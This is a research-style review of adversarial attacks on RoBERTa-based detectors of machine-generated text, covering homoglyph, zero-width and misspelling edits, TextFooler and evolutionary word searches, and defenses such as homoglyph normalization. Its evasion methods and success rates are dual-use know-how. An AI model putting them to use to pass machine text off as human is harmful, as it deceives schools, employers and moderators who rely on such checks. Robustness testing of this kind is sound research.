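# Adversarial attacks on fine-tuned RoBERTa detectors of machine-generated text, and how fluency constraints shape them

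## The detector under test and what counts as a successful attack

A detector of machine-generated text is a classifier that scores how likely it is that a language model, rather than a person, wrote a passage. Shill and Nandi (2026) write in *Attacking Only Half the Data* that institutions now use detectors for academic integrity checks, content moderation and hiring. Many detectors start from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that anyone can download and train further, or "fine-tune", on labeled examples of human and machine text.

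An adversarial attack on a detector edits a machine-generated text until the detector's score is low enough for the text to pass as human. Changing a few words or characters is sometimes sufficient. Researchers use these attacks to test robustness, and the results depend heavily on rules such as how much the attacker may change, whether the edited text must still read well, and what the attacker can find out about the detector.

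### How RoBERTa turns a text into a score

RoBERTa reads text as tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 subword units (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019, *RoBERTa*). A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. The units are built from bytes, which computers use to store characters, so the vocabulary can encode any input without an "unknown" token, and unusual characters reach the model. Replacing a Latin "a" with a homoglyph, a look-alike character such as the Cyrillic "а", changes the bytes and splits the word into different tokens, although the text looks the same to a reader.

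RoBERTa first learned from more than 160 gigabytes of English text by filling in blanks. The training procedure, taken from its predecessor BERT, picks 15% of the tokens in a sequence, hides most of them, and adjusts the model's weights to make the correct tokens more probable given the words on both sides. Sequences are at most 512 tokens long, or roughly 360 English words. Detectors built on RoBERTa usually inherit this limit, so text beyond it has no effect on the score.

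To make a detector out of this, a developer adds a small classification layer. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, describe the plainest version. RoBERTa places a special marker at the start of the text and computes a list of numbers for it that summarizes the whole passage. The added layer takes weighted sums of those numbers and produces two outputs, *h* for "human" and *m* for "machine". A standard formula converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

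D(x) = e^m / (e^m + e^h)

Fine-tuning then penalizes the detector on each labeled example by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. The penalty is about 0.1 for a machine text with a score of 0.9 and about 2.3 for one with a score of 0.1, so confident mistakes dominate the corrections. These corrections reach every weight in the model, about 125 million in the base version of RoBERTa and 355 million in the large one. Because the procedure includes no definition of machine writing, it rewards the use of any difference that separates the two sets of training text, including differences of topic, length or formality that have little to do with authorship.

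The detector calls a text machine-generated when its score is above a threshold. Many tests use 0.5. A more careful method is to set the threshold from the scores of human texts. Shill and Nandi set it at the 99th percentile of the scores for half of their unedited human documents, aiming to flag 1% of human documents, and measured everything on the other half. On one of their two collections, the share of human documents flagged averaged 1.1% across nine detectors.

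### Recall, false positives and AUROC

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of machine texts that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, and a detector that flags every text has perfect recall, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate beside it.

AUROC summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. A value of 1 means perfect ordering, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the detector tends to score human text higher than machine text.

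AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it can be high even when a detector is useless at the threshold its owner has set. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports on a detector based on DeBERTa, a relative of RoBERTa, that was trained on one collection of questions and answers and tested on another. Its AUROC was 0.876, yet its accuracy was 57.3%, close to chance. The machine texts still tended to score higher than the human ones, but the scores had shifted and the old threshold no longer fell between the two groups.

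### Three detectors that recur in the evidence

OpenAI released the oldest of the three in 2019, together with the largest version of GPT-2, its language model of that year. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned both sizes of RoBERTa to distinguish GPT-2's output from WebText, a collection of web pages. The detector was right about 95% of the time on 510-token passages, but it was less accurate on shorter ones, passing 90% only at about 100 tokens, or 70 words. Accuracy also depended on how GPT-2 had picked its words. A language model can choose each word from all possible next words, weighted by probability, or only from the most likely few, and a detector trained on text from one method sometimes did no better than chance on text from another. Training on text from nucleus sampling, which excludes the least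 likely words, transferred best to the other methods.

Liang, Guerrero and Alsmadi (2023), in *Mutation-Based Adversarial Attacks on Neural Text Detectors*, later tested OpenAI's detector on image captions, half written by people and half by a captioning model. It performed little better than guessing even on unedited captions. Captions are very short, and the detector was not trained on output from any captioning model, so we can't tell from this result which factor caused the poor performance.

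The second detector comes from the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus, or HC3. In *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 24,322 English questions with 58,546 human answers and 26,903 ChatGPT answers. About 17,000 of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the rest covered finance, medicine, computer science and general knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of RoBERTa on the English answers in a single pass. The resulting detector had an F1 score of 99.8% on full answers from the same corpus. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are machine-generated.) It scored 81.9% on single sentences, while a version trained on sentences scored 98.4%.

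HC3 is probably an easy corpus for a detector. ChatGPT's answers averaged 198 words and the human answers 143. The human answers also used a larger vocabulary, and volunteers who browsed the collection noted that ChatGPT was formal where people used slang and jokes. When Guo and colleagues removed sentences containing giveaway phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear that", the score on full answers barely changed, so the classifier could use other cues.

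The third is a news detector, RoBERTa-Defense, which Pu, Sarwar and colleagues (2022) built as one of six test targets in *Deepfake Text Detection*. They trained it on 5,000 human-written articles from RealNews, a large news corpus, and 5,000 articles from GROVER, a model that generates fake news. On 4,000 further articles of each kind, its recall was 91.7%, its precision 81.6% and its AUROC 0.939. Because the test set had equal numbers of human and machine articles, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 21%. To evade the detector, an attacker therefore has to bring a text's score below a threshold that about a fifth of the human-written news articles exceeded.

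### Performance outside the training domain

A fine-tuned RoBERTa remains a strong detector in 2026 when the test texts resemble its training texts. Shen and colleagues trained one on each of four benchmarks and found that it roughly matched or beat the specialized detectors that came with those benchmarks. On academic peer reviews, it caught nearly every review written by GPT-4o at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Anchor, a detector designed for peer reviews, caught 63.5% at the same rate.

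MAGE, one of the four benchmarks, contains ten kinds of writing, from Reddit debates to restaurant reviews. To test detection on an unfamiliar kind, they trained a detector on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each. Average AUROC was 0.934, compared with 0.982 for a detector trained on all ten. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell much further, from 80% to 59%.

The detector scored 99.4% of the 10,000 test texts within 0.05 of 0 or 1, so it was almost never unsure, but it was often wrong. It gave 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts a score of 0.95 or higher, so any threshold below 0.95 would have flagged more than 60% of them as machine-generated. Nearly all of its confident errors were of this kind. This complicates attack tests, because a detector that labels most texts machine-generated can also appear to resist attack.

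Other RoBERTa-based detectors show milder forms of the same failure. One in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) caught 87% of machine-generated Wikipedia introductions but wrongly flagged 339 of 2,000 human ones, about 17%. In *Detecting the Machine*, fine-tuned RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.9994 on HC3, but every family of detector lost between 5 and 30 points when the training and test collections differed.

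The three recurring detectors do poorly on newer text. Shen and colleagues ran OpenAI's detector on all four of their benchmarks. *WAVEDETECT* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) ran it on RAID, a benchmark with text from 11 language models in eight domains. Shill and Nandi ran the HC3 detector on a sample from RAID. *ARB* (Perrone and Romano, 2026) included a detector called RoBERTa-Defense in a test on text from four small open models.

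| Detector | Test material | AUROC | Recall (at false-positive rate) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | MAGE, ten kinds of writing | 0.725 | 19.7% (1%) | Shen and colleagues |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | Peer reviews | 0.605 | 11.3% (1%) | Shen and colleagues |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | MIRAGE, five domains | 0.511 | 2.9% (1%) | Shen and colleagues |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | FAID, theses and abstracts | 0.459 | 1.1% (1%) | Shen and colleagues |
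| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | RAID | 0.602 | 4.5% (0.1%) | Liu and colleagues, *WAVEDETECT* |
| HC3 detector | RAID sample | 0.724 | 23% (1%) | Shill and Nandi |
| RoBERTa-Defense | ARB, directly generated text | – | under 3% (1%) | Perrone and Romano |

In the *WAVEDETECT* tests, OpenAI's detector averaged an AUROC of 0.425 on medical and legal text, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

There are now better tools than the older RoBERTa detectors. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the leading closed language models, when simply asked to judge a text, match trained detectors and have false-positive rates near zero. The RoBERTa detectors remain in circulation because they are free, small and public. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) lists OpenAI's detector and the HC3 detector among the widely downloaded ones that an institution without a tool for Kazakh could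 deploy today, and finds that on Kazakh such detectors both miss machine text and flag human writing as machine-generated. Researchers value the same models because published weights make attack experiments repeatable. Results for a detector from 2019 or 2023 do not necessarily apply to a commercial product from 2026.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens, where p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave each token in view of the tokens before it, the definition is:

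perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) )

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the language model assigns to a text's tokens. For example, if four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. This means the model was on average about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. If one of the 0.5 tokens is replaced with a token of probability 0.01 and the other probabilities stay fixed, the product falls to 1/3,200 and the perplexity rises to about 7.5. In practice, the probabilities of later tokens would also change, because they depend on the new token.

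The same swap raises perplexity less in a longer text, by only about 4% at 100 tokens. A limit on the perplexity of a whole document can therefore allow a single word that any reader would find jarring.

Guo and colleagues used the small version of GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of the HC3 answers. ChatGPT's answers clustered at low values, while the human answers were more spread out, with a long tail of high values. A RoBERTa detector doesn't calculate perplexity, but it may have learned to respond to related patterns in word choice. An attacker can use unexpected words to make machine text statistically more like human writing, but a limit on perplexity meant to keep the text readable excludes many of those words.

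### The attack as a constrained search

Let x be a machine text that the detector has correctly flagged, so that D(x) is above the threshold τ. The attacker looks for an edited text x′ that satisfies all of the following:

D(x′) ≤ τ
E(x, x′) ≤ b
G(x, x′) ≤ g
S(x, x′) ≥ s

The first line is the goal, and the others limit how it can be reached. E counts the changed words or characters, and b is the edit budget. G measures damage to the language, such as new grammar errors or higher perplexity, and the limit g is the fluency constraint. S estimates how close the two texts are in meaning, and s is the similarity constraint. *Humanizing Machine-Generated Content* (Zhou, He and Sun, 2024) defines success similarly. The score has to cross the threshold while the distance between the two texts stays under a small limit. The paper's search method adds a list of constraints that every edited text must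 meet.

Without those limits the problem is trivial, since the attacker could replace the whole machine text with a paragraph from a novel. All of the difficulty comes from b, g and s, which researchers choose. The constraints are measured automatically, so an edited text can satisfy each one and still read badly to a person.

The evasion rate is the share of correctly flagged machine texts that the detector no longer flags after the attack. If the attacker finds no permitted edit that works, the text stays flagged and counts as a failure. When the attacker leaves alone the texts that the detector had already missed, the new recall is simply

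recall after attack = recall before attack × (1 − evasion rate)

A detector with 90% recall that faces an evasion rate of 50% ends up at 45%. The size of the drop depends on the initial recall. On RAID, the HC3 detector catches 23% of machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate, so even a perfect attack could lower its recall by only 23 points. The formula also leaves out human text, which some newer tests attack as well.

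Much of the theory of adversarial attacks was developed for images, where the search is easier because pixels can change by tiny amounts. No one notices when a pixel's brightness goes from 128 to 129. An attacker can use calculus to find which way to push every pixel at once, and thousands of these invisible changes can add up to a wrong answer. Text can't be changed this gradually. The detector does convert each token into a list of numbers, and an attacker with access to the model can compute the direction in which to move them, but the shifted numbers almost never correspond to an actual word. The attacker has to switch to a different token, and readers can see every switch except for a few tricks with characters. Even a one-letter change may reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "now" becomes "not".

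If an attacker may replace any five words in a 100-word text, with 20 candidates for each, there are about 240 trillion versions to check, so practical attacks test only a small fraction of them. Zhou and colleagues use the computed directions, or gradients, only to help estimate word importance, meaning how much each word contributes to the score. A separate language model proposes replacements that fit the gap, and the attack tests these one position at a time. Such a search can miss a successful edit, so a low evasion rate sometimes reflects a weak search rather than a robust detector.

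### What the attacker can find out

With full access, often called the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. This is realistic for all three detectors above if their weights are public. Zhou and colleagues treated the HC3 detector as white-box because its parameters and training-test split are available.

An attacker who can only submit texts and see their scores has less than full access, but the scores are still a good guide. A swap that lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.91 is evidently worth keeping, even though the text remains flagged. The scores may be less useful if the detector is very confident and its interface rounds them. Most of the scores that Shen and colleagues recorded were close to 0 or 1, and an attacker who sees "1.00" every time learns little about which swaps help.

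If the detector returns only a label, the attacker can't distinguish a score of 0.98 from one of 0.91 and gets no sign of progress until a text crosses the threshold. One workaround is to collect many labels and use them to train a surrogate model, whose scores and gradients the attacker can inspect freely.

In the last case, the attacker has no access to the detector. Pu and colleagues argue that this case deserves more attention, because a detector's owner may never open it to the public and may notice someone who sends hundreds of nearly identical texts. Their attack sends the detector no queries and uses only a publicly available language model to pick the words to change. The attacker cannot tell whether an edit has worked, so must decide in advance how many words to change.

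## Testing with character edits

The easiest robustness test to run changes single characters and leaves the wording alone. It needs only a short script, with no queries to the detector and no language model to suggest replacements. Besides homoglyph swaps, researchers use zero-width edits, which insert characters that take up no room on the screen, and misspelling edits, which replace words with common misspellings.

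### How the tokens change while the page stays readable

Suppose a script replaces the first "a" in "language" with the Cyrillic "а". Computers store the Latin letter as one byte (97) and the Cyrillic letter as two (208 and 176). RoBERTa's tokenizer builds tokens by joining bytes that often occur together in ordinary text, where a Cyrillic letter almost never appears inside an English word. It has a single token for "language" but none for the altered version, which it splits into at least three pieces: "l", the Cyrillic letter, and one or more tokens for "nguage".

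RoBERTa then looks up a list of numbers for each piece and, layer by layer, adjusts each list based on all the others. The altered word therefore changes the numbers for the untouched words around it. Liang and colleagues suspect that this magnifies the effect of small edits.

Misspellings are a milder edit. The tokenizer usually splits a misspelled word too, but into fragments of ordinary English, and the human texts that detectors train on contain the same mistakes.

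The zero-width edit is the most drastic. For the *RAID* benchmark, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) inserted an invisible space at every other character, which adds about 500 spaces to a 1,000-character text. Each space and each two-character fragment between spaces needs at least one token, so the text takes up about 1,000 tokens. A detector with RoBERTa's usual limit of 512 tokens would process only about half of the text, and only as these fragments.

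Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, write that homoglyphs turn common tokens into rare or "unknown" ones. With RoBERTa's byte-based vocabulary, the tokens become rare but not unknown. Some other tokenizers replace anything outside their vocabulary with a catch-all marker, which hides the original character from the model. A RoBERTa detector instead receives tokens for the homoglyph itself, such as a Cyrillic letter. It could learn that Cyrillic letters are suspicious inside English words, but only if its training texts included examples.

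### The 2020 test on OpenAI's detector

Wolff and Wolff (2020) ran an early test of this kind in *Attacking Neural Text Detectors*. They used OpenAI's detector to score 5,000 texts from the largest GPT-2 model, generated by sampling each word from the 40 most likely candidates. Recall on the unedited texts was 97.44%.

They then swapped 1.5% of the characters in each text, at random positions. That is about 30 letters in the one example they print in full, which has roughly 2,000 characters. When the swapped letters were "a" and "e", recall fell to 13.57%. Swapping every "a" and "e" lowered recall to 0.26%, or about 13 texts in 5,000.

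At the same 1.5% rate, swapping vowels lowered recall much more than swapping consonants. Recall was 16.11% with only "e" swapped and 20.40% with only "a", against 36.94% for "c" and 42.25% for "p". Wolff and Wolff don't explain the difference. It may arise because "e" and "a" occur in "the", "and", "a" and "are", so swapping them breaks up short words found in nearly every sentence. The figures aren't perfectly comparable, because Wolff and Wolff discarded any text with too few of the target letters, so each figure comes from a somewhat different set of at least 2,500 texts. Replacing "e" with an accented "é", which any reader would notice, gave 18.11%, close to the result for the invisible Cyrillic swap.

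For the misspelling test, they replaced 5% of the words in each text with entries from Wikipedia's list of common misspellings, and recall fell to 22.68%. They describe both kinds of edit as relatively imperceptible. That is fair for homoglyphs, but at 5%, a 300-word article would have 15 misspellings, which most readers would notice.

The edits also worked on GROVER's detector, though each was tested on only 20 texts. Before the homoglyph edit, the detector's public demo labeled 19 of the 20 machine-generated with high confidence. After the edit, it labeled 16 of them human. In a separate batch of 20 with the same starting result, it labeled 10 human after the misspelling edit.

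### Does the detector recognize human writing at all?

OpenAI's detector classified text that mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters within a word as human, although neither people nor GPT-2 typically write that way. Wolff and Wolff concluded that the detector learns the characteristics of machine text and classifies everything else as human.

A second measurement is consistent with this interpretation. It used 50 texts of each kind and recorded each word's rank among the small GPT-2's predictions for the next word. The average rank was 14 for machine text, 128 for human text and 371 for machine text with every "a" and "e" swapped. The swaps made the machine text much less predictable than human writing, so a detector with a good model of human writing could reasonably reject it. A fluency constraint based on perplexity would probably reject it too, even though a reader sees nothing wrong.

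The detector cannot answer "neither", because its probabilities for "human" and "machine" always add up to one. Training corrects its outputs only on the texts in the training set, so if none of those mix alphabets, training does not determine which label a mixed text will get.

More recent tests on RAID allow a comparison of OpenAI's detector with the HC3 detector. Dugan and colleagues set the threshold to flag 5% of human texts, and Shill and Nandi set it to flag 1%. The AUROC column compares edited machine text with unedited human text.

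| Edit | OpenAI's detector, recall (Dugan and colleagues) | HC3 detector, recall (Shill and Nandi) | HC3 detector, AUROC (Shill and Nandi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 23% | 0.72 |
| Homoglyphs | 21.3% | 0% | 0.08 |
| Zero-width spaces | – | 0% | 0.02 |
| Extra ordinary spaces | 40.1% | 0% | 0.07 |
| Paragraph breaks between sentences | – | 1% | 0.39 |
| Misspellings | 39.5% | 21% | 0.71 |

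An AUROC of 0.02 means the edited machine texts almost always scored lower than real human writing. Wolff and Wolff's claim that broken-up text counts as extremely human therefore holds for the HC3 detector. Edited human texts also fell below the threshold.

The paragraph breaks produced perhaps the most surprising result. They are visible, look normal and leave every letter unchanged, yet they reduced the HC3 detector's recall from 23% to 1%. The detector had probably learned something about line breaks from its training data that has little to do with authorship.

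Misspellings hardly affected the HC3 detector but lowered the score of OpenAI's detector by 17 points, even though Shill and Nandi found that RAID's misspelling edit changes only about 1% of the words. GPT-2 seldom misspells common words and people on the web often do, so OpenAI's detector may have learned to associate typos with human authors. That can't be the full explanation, because the HC3 detector was trained on thousands of Reddit answers and should have learned the same association.

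OpenAI's detector also flagged a larger share of edited texts here than in 2020. Dugan and colleagues replaced all 22 upper- and lower-case letters for which they had a look-alike, and the detector still flagged 21.3% of the texts. In Wolff and Wolff's test, replacing just two letters throughout reduced the share flagged to 0.26%. The threshold may account for much of this difference. If a detector gives most texts scores very close to 0 or 1, the threshold that flags 5% of human texts can be unusually low, and the detector then also flags edited texts whose scores have dropped a long way.

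### Why image captions make weak evidence

Liang and colleagues borrowed their method from software testing, where programmers plant small faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them. They defined nine "mutation operators", or editing rules. Six replace "a" with the Greek "α" or "e" with the Greek "ε" in articles, adjectives or adverbs, and the other three delete those words. The adjectives and adverbs come from lists of 527 and 255 words, respectively.

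They applied the rules to machine-generated captions for 10,000 photographs, each of which also had five human captions. OpenAI's detector had an AUROC of 0.638 before the edits. Deleting words lowered it to between 0.25 and 0.37, and the letter swaps lowered it to about 0.07.

A value of 0.07 is far below chance, so the swaps clearly pushed scores down. But the detector barely separated the two groups without them, so it had few correct classifications for the swaps to reverse, and this experiment can't show how well a working detector would resist. The captions are also short, typically about ten words, so altering one article changes a tenth of the text, while the same edit would change far less of a news story. The Greek letters are poor look-alikes too, and a reader would probably notice "αn apple".

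The figures may also contain an error. For all three detectors that Liang and colleagues tested, the AUROC after swaps in articles matches the AUROC after swaps in adjectives to four decimal places, even though the accuracy figures for the two edits differ.

The most useful result comes from a version whose final layer they trained on captions. Its score started at 0.863, respectable for such short texts, and fell to 0.324 after letter swaps in articles and 0.196 after letter swaps in adverbs. A third version, trained on captions with randomly removed words, did slightly better. The caption results therefore support the claim that letter swaps lower scores, but not an estimate of how often swaps would get a normal-length text past a detector.

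### A much weaker effect in 2026

Creanga and Dinu tested a RoBERTa detector trained on M4, a collection of human and machine text from WikiHow, Wikipedia, Reddit, arXiv and peer reviews. Most of the machine text in their sample came from Bloomz, an open language model. They followed Wolff and Wolff's method but varied the share of swapped characters. The detector had flagged every text before the edits.

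| Characters swapped | Average swaps per text | Evasion rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0.981 |
| 5% | 14.6 | 13% | 0.868 |
| 10% | 29.7 | 32% | 0.682 |
| 15% | 45.1 | 40% | 0.600 |
| 20% | 60.2 | 41% | 0.590 |
| 30% | 89.3 | 41% | 0.584 |

In 2020, swapping 1.5% of the characters evaded the detector about 86% of the time. In Creanga and Dinu's tests, swapping three times that share succeeded 13% of the time, and no amount of swapping succeeded more than 41% of the time. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a 30% success rate at the same default threshold without stating how many characters they swapped. The exact ceiling is therefore a little uncertain, but the difference from the 2020 result is too large for that to matter.

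The number of swaps doesn't explain the difference in results. Wolff and Wolff may have made twice as many swaps at 1.5% as Creanga and Dinu did at 5%, because Creanga and Dinu's texts were short. Their average of 14.6 swaps implies only about 300 characters to choose from in each text. But at 10%, Creanga and Dinu made about 30 swaps per text, roughly as many as in the 2020 example and more densely packed, and the evasion rate was still only 32%.

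The choice of letters could matter more, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. Wolff and Wolff got their best results by swapping only "a" and "e". A random mix of letters includes consonants, which had less effect in their test, but even "p", their least effective letter, reduced recall to 42.25% at the 1.5% rate.

The detectors themselves are a better candidate. At the default threshold of 0.5, Creanga and Dinu's detector flagged 76.3% of human-written arXiv abstracts as machine-generated. If it labels most unfamiliar text that way, many edited texts will stay flagged however many letters the attacker swaps.

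The mean scores are consistent with this. With 20% of characters swapped, the detector flagged 59% of the texts and the mean score was 0.590, as one would expect if about 59% of the texts scored near 1 and the rest near 0. The edits therefore probably didn't push scores toward the middle, and swapping more than 20% of characters seems to have moved almost no texts from one group to the other. Scores for individual texts would settle the question, as would applying the same edits to human text.

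The attack's success also depends on the threshold. Raising it to 0.9999 removed the false positives on human abstracts, but recall on unedited machine text dropped to 1.2% and the attack's success rate rose to 97%. Creanga and Dinu found no single threshold that worked well.

### Seven detectors under the same edits

Creo and Pudasaini (2024), in *SilverSpeak*, tested homoglyphs on a wider range of detectors, using collections of 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts. They swapped between 5% and 20% of the characters at random, or every character that had a look-alike. They scored the detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when all verdicts are correct and 0 when they have no relation to the truth. The average over all detectors and collections fell from 0.64 to 0.17 when 5% of the characters were swapped, and to −0.01 when every character with a look-alike was.

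Two of the seven detectors use RoBERTa. One, ArguGPT, was trained on human and machine-written argumentative essays. Before the edits, it scored above 0.9 on academic abstracts, student essays and news, and 0.39 on stories. After random swaps at a rate of 5%, it flagged no machine text in any of the four collections. Since random letters were enough to defeat ArguGPT, the choice of letters is an even less plausible explanation for the low evasion rates of 2026. The other, OpenAI's detector, also failed after the edits, but this adds little evidence because it had scored at most 0.47 before them, and below zero on two collections.

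To see why ArguGPT failed, Creo and Pudasaini removed its final layer and plotted the remaining layers' output for each abstract in two dimensions. Unedited human and machine abstracts formed two separate groups. Abstracts with 10% of their characters swapped all fell in a third group, with human and machine texts mixed together. The final layer had not been trained on anything in that area, and its dividing line happened to put the whole group on the human side.

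Not every detector errs in that direction. DetectGPT, which compares a text's probability under a language model with that of slightly altered copies, called nearly everything human at a 5% swap rate but nearly everything machine-generated at 20%. Ghostbuster, a classifier that uses word probabilities from several weaker language models, made the same switch. Creanga and Dinu's detector, though based on RoBERTa, still labeled most of the edited texts machine-generated.

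Wolff and Wolff's conclusion therefore seems too general, though it describes OpenAI's 2019 detector, ArguGPT and the HC3 detector well. More broadly, a detector's output on text unlike its training data is close to arbitrary. The detector that Shen and colleagues tested on an unfamiliar kind of writing made the opposite mistake and labeled most of the human texts machine-generated.

### Input handling and language

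Dugan and colleagues judged their look-alike letters undetectable to the untrained eye, so they swapped every letter that had one. A program can find these swaps almost instantly by checking whether a word mixes alphabets. Creanga and Dinu reduced the evasion rate from 41% to 2% with a table that maps look-alikes back to Latin letters. Such checks need some care because, as Creo and Pudasaini point out, scientific articles use Greek letters legitimately.

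A detector's performance on a homoglyph test may depend mostly on whether its developer included a step of this kind. In the RAID tests, one commercial detector's recall fell from 85.0% to 9.3% under homoglyphs, while another's went from 66.5% to 66.2%. Dugan and colleagues couldn't inspect either product, but a difference that large is easier to explain by how the detectors handle characters than by how well they analyze prose. A recall of zero in this test shows that a detector reads raw characters without checking them, but it is very weak evidence of how the detector would judge the same passage in different words.

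Misspellings are harder to filter out than homoglyphs because they use ordinary letters, which a check for foreign characters won't flag, and because people often make them too. A spell-checker could correct them before the text reaches the detector, but it would also correct mistakes in human writing, which the detector may use as evidence of a human author. Wolff and Wolff expected edits that resemble human habits, including changes of grammar and word choice, to be much harder to defend against than homoglyphs.

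## Replacing words when the detector's scores can be queried

A character filter can't catch an attack that replaces whole words, because the new text uses real words with ordinary letters and spacing. Most replacements barely change the detector's score, but an attacker who can submit texts and read the scores can find useful ones by trial and error.

### TextFooler

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, a procedure that later detector tests often use as a baseline. TextFooler was designed for classifiers of reviews and news, but it works on any classifier that returns a score.

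TextFooler starts by estimating word importance. It deletes the first word of the text, submits the remainder and records how far the score falls. Then it restores that word, deletes the second, and continues to the end:

I(w) = D(x) − D(x without w)

Suppose a detector gives a machine-generated text a score of 0.98. If deleting "comprehensive" lowers the score to 0.90, that word has an importance of 0.08, and if deleting "weather" lowers it to 0.975, that word has an importance of 0.005. When a deletion changes the detector's label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the score for the opposite label. The two scores sum to one, so this doubles the importance of those words, which already ranked highest.

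TextFooler then works down the list, skipping function words such as "the" and "when". For each other word, it collects up to 50 synonyms, discards those that fail its checks on grammar and meaning, and submits the text once with each remaining synonym. If any of them reverse the verdict, it picks the version closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the synonym that gives the lowest score, if that is below the current score, and goes on to the next word. The attack fails if it reaches the end of the list without reversing the verdict.

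This is a greedy search, meaning that it takes the best option at each step and never reconsiders. It saves queries but can miss edits that would have worked. The ranking of words can also be inaccurate, because deleting a word leaves a broken sentence, and the detector may respond to the break as well as to the missing word. If either of two stock phrases is enough to keep the score high, deleting a word from one barely changes the score, so the words in both look unimportant. TextFooler also ranks the words only once, so the ranking may be out of date after several replacements.

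Even so, the attack worked well against the classifiers of its time. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, on five datasets and attacked 1,000 texts from each.

| Texts | Average length (words) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| News items, by topic | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
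| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| Film reviews, full length | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| News articles, real or fake | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

It also works against detectors of machine-generated text. It had a higher evasion rate than the query-free attack of Pu and colleagues on all six targets they tested.

### The cost in queries

For a hypothetical machine-generated text of 150 words, ranking the words takes 150 queries, one for each word. If TextFooler then tests 20 candidates for each of 20 words, it makes another 400, for a total of about 550.

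Real counts are similar or somewhat higher. The Yelp reviews averaged 152 words, and TextFooler used 827 queries on each to replace about 21 words. Excluding the queries used for ranking, that is about 32 per word replaced, although some went to words that it tried and left unchanged. In *GradEscape*, Meng, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that TextFooler needed 500 to 700 queries per text against detectors of machine text, and they considered this impractical in real-world settings.

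One reason is that the queries are easy to recognize. In the ranking stage of the invented example, the owner of an online detector would receive 150 copies of one text, each missing a different word. Any two copies differ by just two words, and ordinary users have no reason to submit such a set. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) note in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that online classification services in general are more likely to detect and block someone who sends many similar queries. The attack is also expensive if the service charges for each check.

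These obstacles disappear if the detector's weights are public. Attackers can run the model on their own computer, where thousands of queries cost very little and nobody else sees them. Most published robustness tests work this way. A high query count is therefore a reason to think an online service is safer in practice, but it doesn't make the underlying model more robust.

### Evolving a group of texts

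TextFooler improves a single text one word at a time. *Red Teaming Language Model Detectors with Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead uses an evolutionary search, which works on a "population" of edited texts. A language model such as ChatGPT first suggests replacements that suit the context. The search then creates ten versions of the machine text, each with a different random set of replacements, and submits them all to the detector.

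The versions with the lowest scores become the "elites", and the search builds the next population by crossover, which combines replacements from different elites. If one elite has "results" in place of "findings" and another has "thrilling" in place of "exciting", a version in the next generation can have both. The search repeats scoring, selection and crossover for several generations.

An evolutionary search can find combinations of replacements that a greedy search misses. Suppose two replacements lower the score only when they appear together. TextFooler tests each one separately and rejects both because neither lowers the score alone. In an evolutionary search, the starting texts already contain several replacements, so a useful pair may turn up by chance and survive.

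It can also need fewer queries, because it has no ranking stage and each query tests several replacements together. Shi and colleagues used 70 queries per text and changed about seven tokens. They allowed changes to at most 20% of the eligible words, which excluded function words and proper nouns. Their texts may have been fairly short, but length doesn't explain the whole difference, since TextFooler needed 357 queries on news items of only 43 words. They did not include TextFooler in their comparison, so their results don't show which search is stronger for a given number of queries.

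Shi and colleagues first attacked the large version of OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, using up to 100 texts from GPT-2. Their evolutionary search evaded the detector 68% of the time. Replacing words at random with the same language model's suggestions worked only 2% of the time, so nearly all of the search's success came from using the detector's scores. Rewriting the text with a paraphrasing model called DIPPER worked 4% of the time. They suggest that the detector had learned patterns specific to GPT-2, which random changes seldom remove.

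The second target was OpenAI's AI Text Classifier, a fine-tuned language model that the company offered online in 2023. The test texts were ChatGPT's continuations of news stories and its answers to questions from Reddit. The threshold was 0.9.

| Texts | Edits | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| News continuations | None | 30% | 0.888 |
| News continuations | Random replacements | 2% | 0.699 |
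| News continuations | Evolutionary search | 0% | 0.434 |
| Reddit answers | None | 54% | 0.871 |
| Reddit answers | Random replacements | 2% | 0.590 |
| Reddit answers | Evolutionary search | 0% | 0.315 |

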